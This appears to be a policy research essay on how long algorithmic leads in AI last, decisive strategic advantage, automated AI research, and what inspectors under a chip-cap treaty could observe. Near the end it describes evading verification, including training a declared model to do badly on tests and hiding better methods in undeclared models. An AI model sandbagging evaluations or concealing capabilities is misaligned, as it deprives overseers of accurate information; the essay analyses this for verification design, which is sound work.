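The lag that Epoch AI measures between Chinese and American models differs from L in the formula because it excludes the months of secrecy and depends on chips and distillation.

Even without secrecy, distillation or a chip gap, a rival's capability lag would understate its lag in methods. On Epoch's original scale, the frontier rose by about 0.55 points a year, with better methods contributing about 0.3 and more compute the rest. A rival with the same growing supply of chips but methods 14 months old would be about 0.35 points behind. The frontier gains that much in under eight months, so the 14-month lag in methods would look like an eight-month lag in capability.

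If a compute cap kept both countries' compute fixed and equal, frontier models would improve only as fast as methods did. The lag in model capabilities would then equal the lag in methods, as long as both countries released their best models promptly. Benchmark comparisons would therefore be better evidence about methods than they are now.

### How long a lead can stay hidden

A lead is *hidden* while outsiders do not know that the method works. It is *decisive* if the leader can use it to do something that a rival cannot undo after catching up. A lead can be either one without the other. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla rule before DeepMind published it, but nothing irreversible followed. The world learned of the American atomic bomb in August 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to test its own.

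A laboratory can hide a method most easily by withholding the model that uses it. The table shows what is known about four models that their developers held back.

| Model | Held back | What ended the wait | What outsiders could then use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, DeepMind | 12 months | A paper in December 2021 | A description of the model and its results |
| GPT-4, OpenAI | About 7 months after the main training run | Release in March 2023 | Its answers, but not its design |
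| o1, OpenAI | At least 10 months | Release of o1-preview in September 2024 | Its answers, a few full examples of reasoning and the outline of the method |
| Mythos, Anthropic | 1 month before test results appeared | Published test results in 2026 | Only the results, with no general release |

Judging by the second column, the period of secrecy got much shorter. But outsiders got less from the Mythos results than from the o1 release, since they could not use Mythos or train on its answers.

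Outsiders also could not tell from the results whether Mythos owed its strength to a new method, better data or more compute. If it did contain a new method, that method stayed hidden after Anthropic published the results. Rivals knew that this level of performance was reachable, which might encourage them to pursue it, but they did not know how to reach it. The known delays for whole models run from one month to a year, but a method inside a model could stay hidden for longer.

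### When a lead could decide something

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world a *decisive strategic advantage*. A smaller lead could still matter, for example by letting one country break into another's military networks and stay there. In either case, the leader has to train a model with the new method and then use it before its rival has the method too:

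training time + time to use the model < method lag.

If a training run takes three months, the 14-month lag for reasoning models leaves the leader 11 months to act. If the lag is only four months because the secret got out at once, the leader has one month.

The argument that a lead of months erodes before it matters depends on two claims. The first, that methods don't stay secret, is well supported for methods that are visible in a product but much less so for those that leave no trace. The second is that a well-funded rival can copy a method within months. The known cases support this, but most are famous successes that many laboratories wanted to copy.

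An algorithmic lead is also modest while it lasts. At the threefold rate, each of the three lags in the table gives the leader less than a fourfold advantage. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports that compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, far more than the shared gains from methods. It concludes that no developer is likely to stay ahead without rapidly growing access to compute. However, it also finds that the compute developers need to reach a given capability differs by a factor of up to 61. That figure compares the extremes, but it is a reason not to assume that every laboratory is within a few months of every other.

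The last premise, that a country cannot do anything irreversible in a few months, has the least direct evidence. People usually argue for it from past races. The Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit in October 1957 and the United States followed less than four months later, so the first satellite brought prestige but no lasting control of space. The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years and did not stop the Soviet programme. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. The United States was already building satellites when the Soviet one flew, so the four-month gap does not show how long copying takes. Also, neither satellites nor bombs could do research on their own successors, as AI might.

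Some people expect short leads to become decisive because they think AI systems will do much of the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that algorithmic progress comes largely from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early. If research ran four times as fast, a yearly algorithmic gain of 3 times would become 3⁴, or 81 times. A four-month lag would then be worth a factor of 4.3 instead of 1.4, and a seven-month lag a factor of 13 instead of 1.9.

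The argument also depends on the leader benefiting more than its rivals. Epoch AI thinks this is plausible, because the company with the best models and the most chips can run more AI researchers. The author judges that such gains were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing in April 2026, and expects that to change within a few years. Restricting release would protect the lead, because rivals need to query a model to distil it. As Buck points out, a company confident of its lead would also feel less pressure to release anything, so the recent trend towards shorter periods of secrecy could reverse.

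The remaining premise is that research keeps paying off when compute does not grow. Researchers often sum this up in a number r, the returns to research. If doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, then r = 1 means that efficiency doubles too. Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that doubling their efficiency doubles the research they do each month. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

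2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last and progress keeps speeding up. With r = 0.5, each takes twice as long and the process fizzles out.

Epoch AI reports that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Some of them assume that methods improve threefold a year, and assuming a tenfold rate instead would raise them several-fold. But they also credit research with gains that came from larger training runs, and correcting for this would lower them. The author leans against an explosion, though he gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in one year.

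The dispute therefore depends largely on whether methods can keep improving quickly without more compute. A cap on chips would limit the number of AI systems a country can run as researchers and the size of its experiments, which would weaken the case for decisive leads where it is already uncertain. At today's speed of research, the stronger evidence suggests that short leads erode. But that evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research, so it is a weak guide to how long a lead would last once AI systems do.

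### What an agreement capping chips could observe

Several draft agreements set their limits in training operations, since inspectors can define and measure these fairly easily. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which only four give numbers. Those four would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is at the strict end. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

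The monitored band is partly a buffer against better methods. According to the draft, models trained with 10^22 operations have so far appeared harmless, but this could change. The catch-up rate is the relevant rate here because it measures how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. If g is 3, a capability that now takes 10^24 operations will take 10^22 after about four years. At Scher's best guess of 20, this takes about 18 months, and at 60 it takes less than 14 months.

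*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that even if governments kept lowering the compute threshold, developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics card were ever enough, limits based on compute would probably become unworkable.

MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms. Counting chips may not reveal such research, so inspectors would have to look for signs of progress as well.

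Publications are the easiest sign of a hidden lead to monitor. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they might be working on a bomb. The same inference is much weaker for AI, because American companies already withhold methods for commercial reasons. Chinese companies still publish a lot, so it would be more informative if they suddenly stopped, but that could also mean that they needed to make money from closed models.

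Outsiders can often see where researchers move, but seldom what they know. They can date a few senior moves, such as Yao Shunyu's from OpenAI to Tencent, and those took months to affect a model. Researchers who stop attending conferences may have joined a secret project or failed to get permission to travel. An agreement could require countries to list the staff who work on large training runs, but a country with a secret project would leave that project's staff off the list.

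Evaluations are more promising because, under an agreement, inspectors would know how much compute went into a declared model. They could use the formula that Epoch AI's team used to subtract the effect of compute from the model's score and see how good its methods were. Suppose two countries each train a model with 10^24 operations, and one scores 0.3 points higher, about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 and o1. With k at 0.168, the better model's methods are equivalent to 6 times as much compute. With the lowest and highest of the Llama estimates of k, 0.12 and 0.20, the multiple would be 12 or 4.5. The test would reliably show a large lead but would not measure its size precisely.

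Inspectors could also watch for a sudden acceleration in scores. In Epoch's simulations, when progress doubled in speed across all models, the test detected it within two to three months. The same test raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the test caught every one, 100 periods would produce ten true alarms and about 34 false ones. Epoch recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, alongside other evidence.

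MIRI's draft calls for evaluating models trained in the monitored band and would give inspectors access to their training data, subject to restrictions. Since some recent gains came from better data, that access could reveal improvements that reading the code would miss. All of these checks apply only to models that a country declares. A country could use its ordinary methods in declared runs and keep the better ones for a hidden model, or train a declared model to do badly on tests.

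Limits on research would also make successful cheating more valuable. The formula g^(L/12) gives a steady advantage when both countries keep improving. If one country obeys a research ban and the other secretly continues, L grows by a month every month. At a yearly factor of 3, the cheating country would have three times its rival's effective compute after one year and nine times after two. Secrecy would slow its research, as strict security slows any laboratory, and leaks could help the other country partly catch up. But a country that had stopped its own research would have fewer people able to recognise a stolen method or use it.
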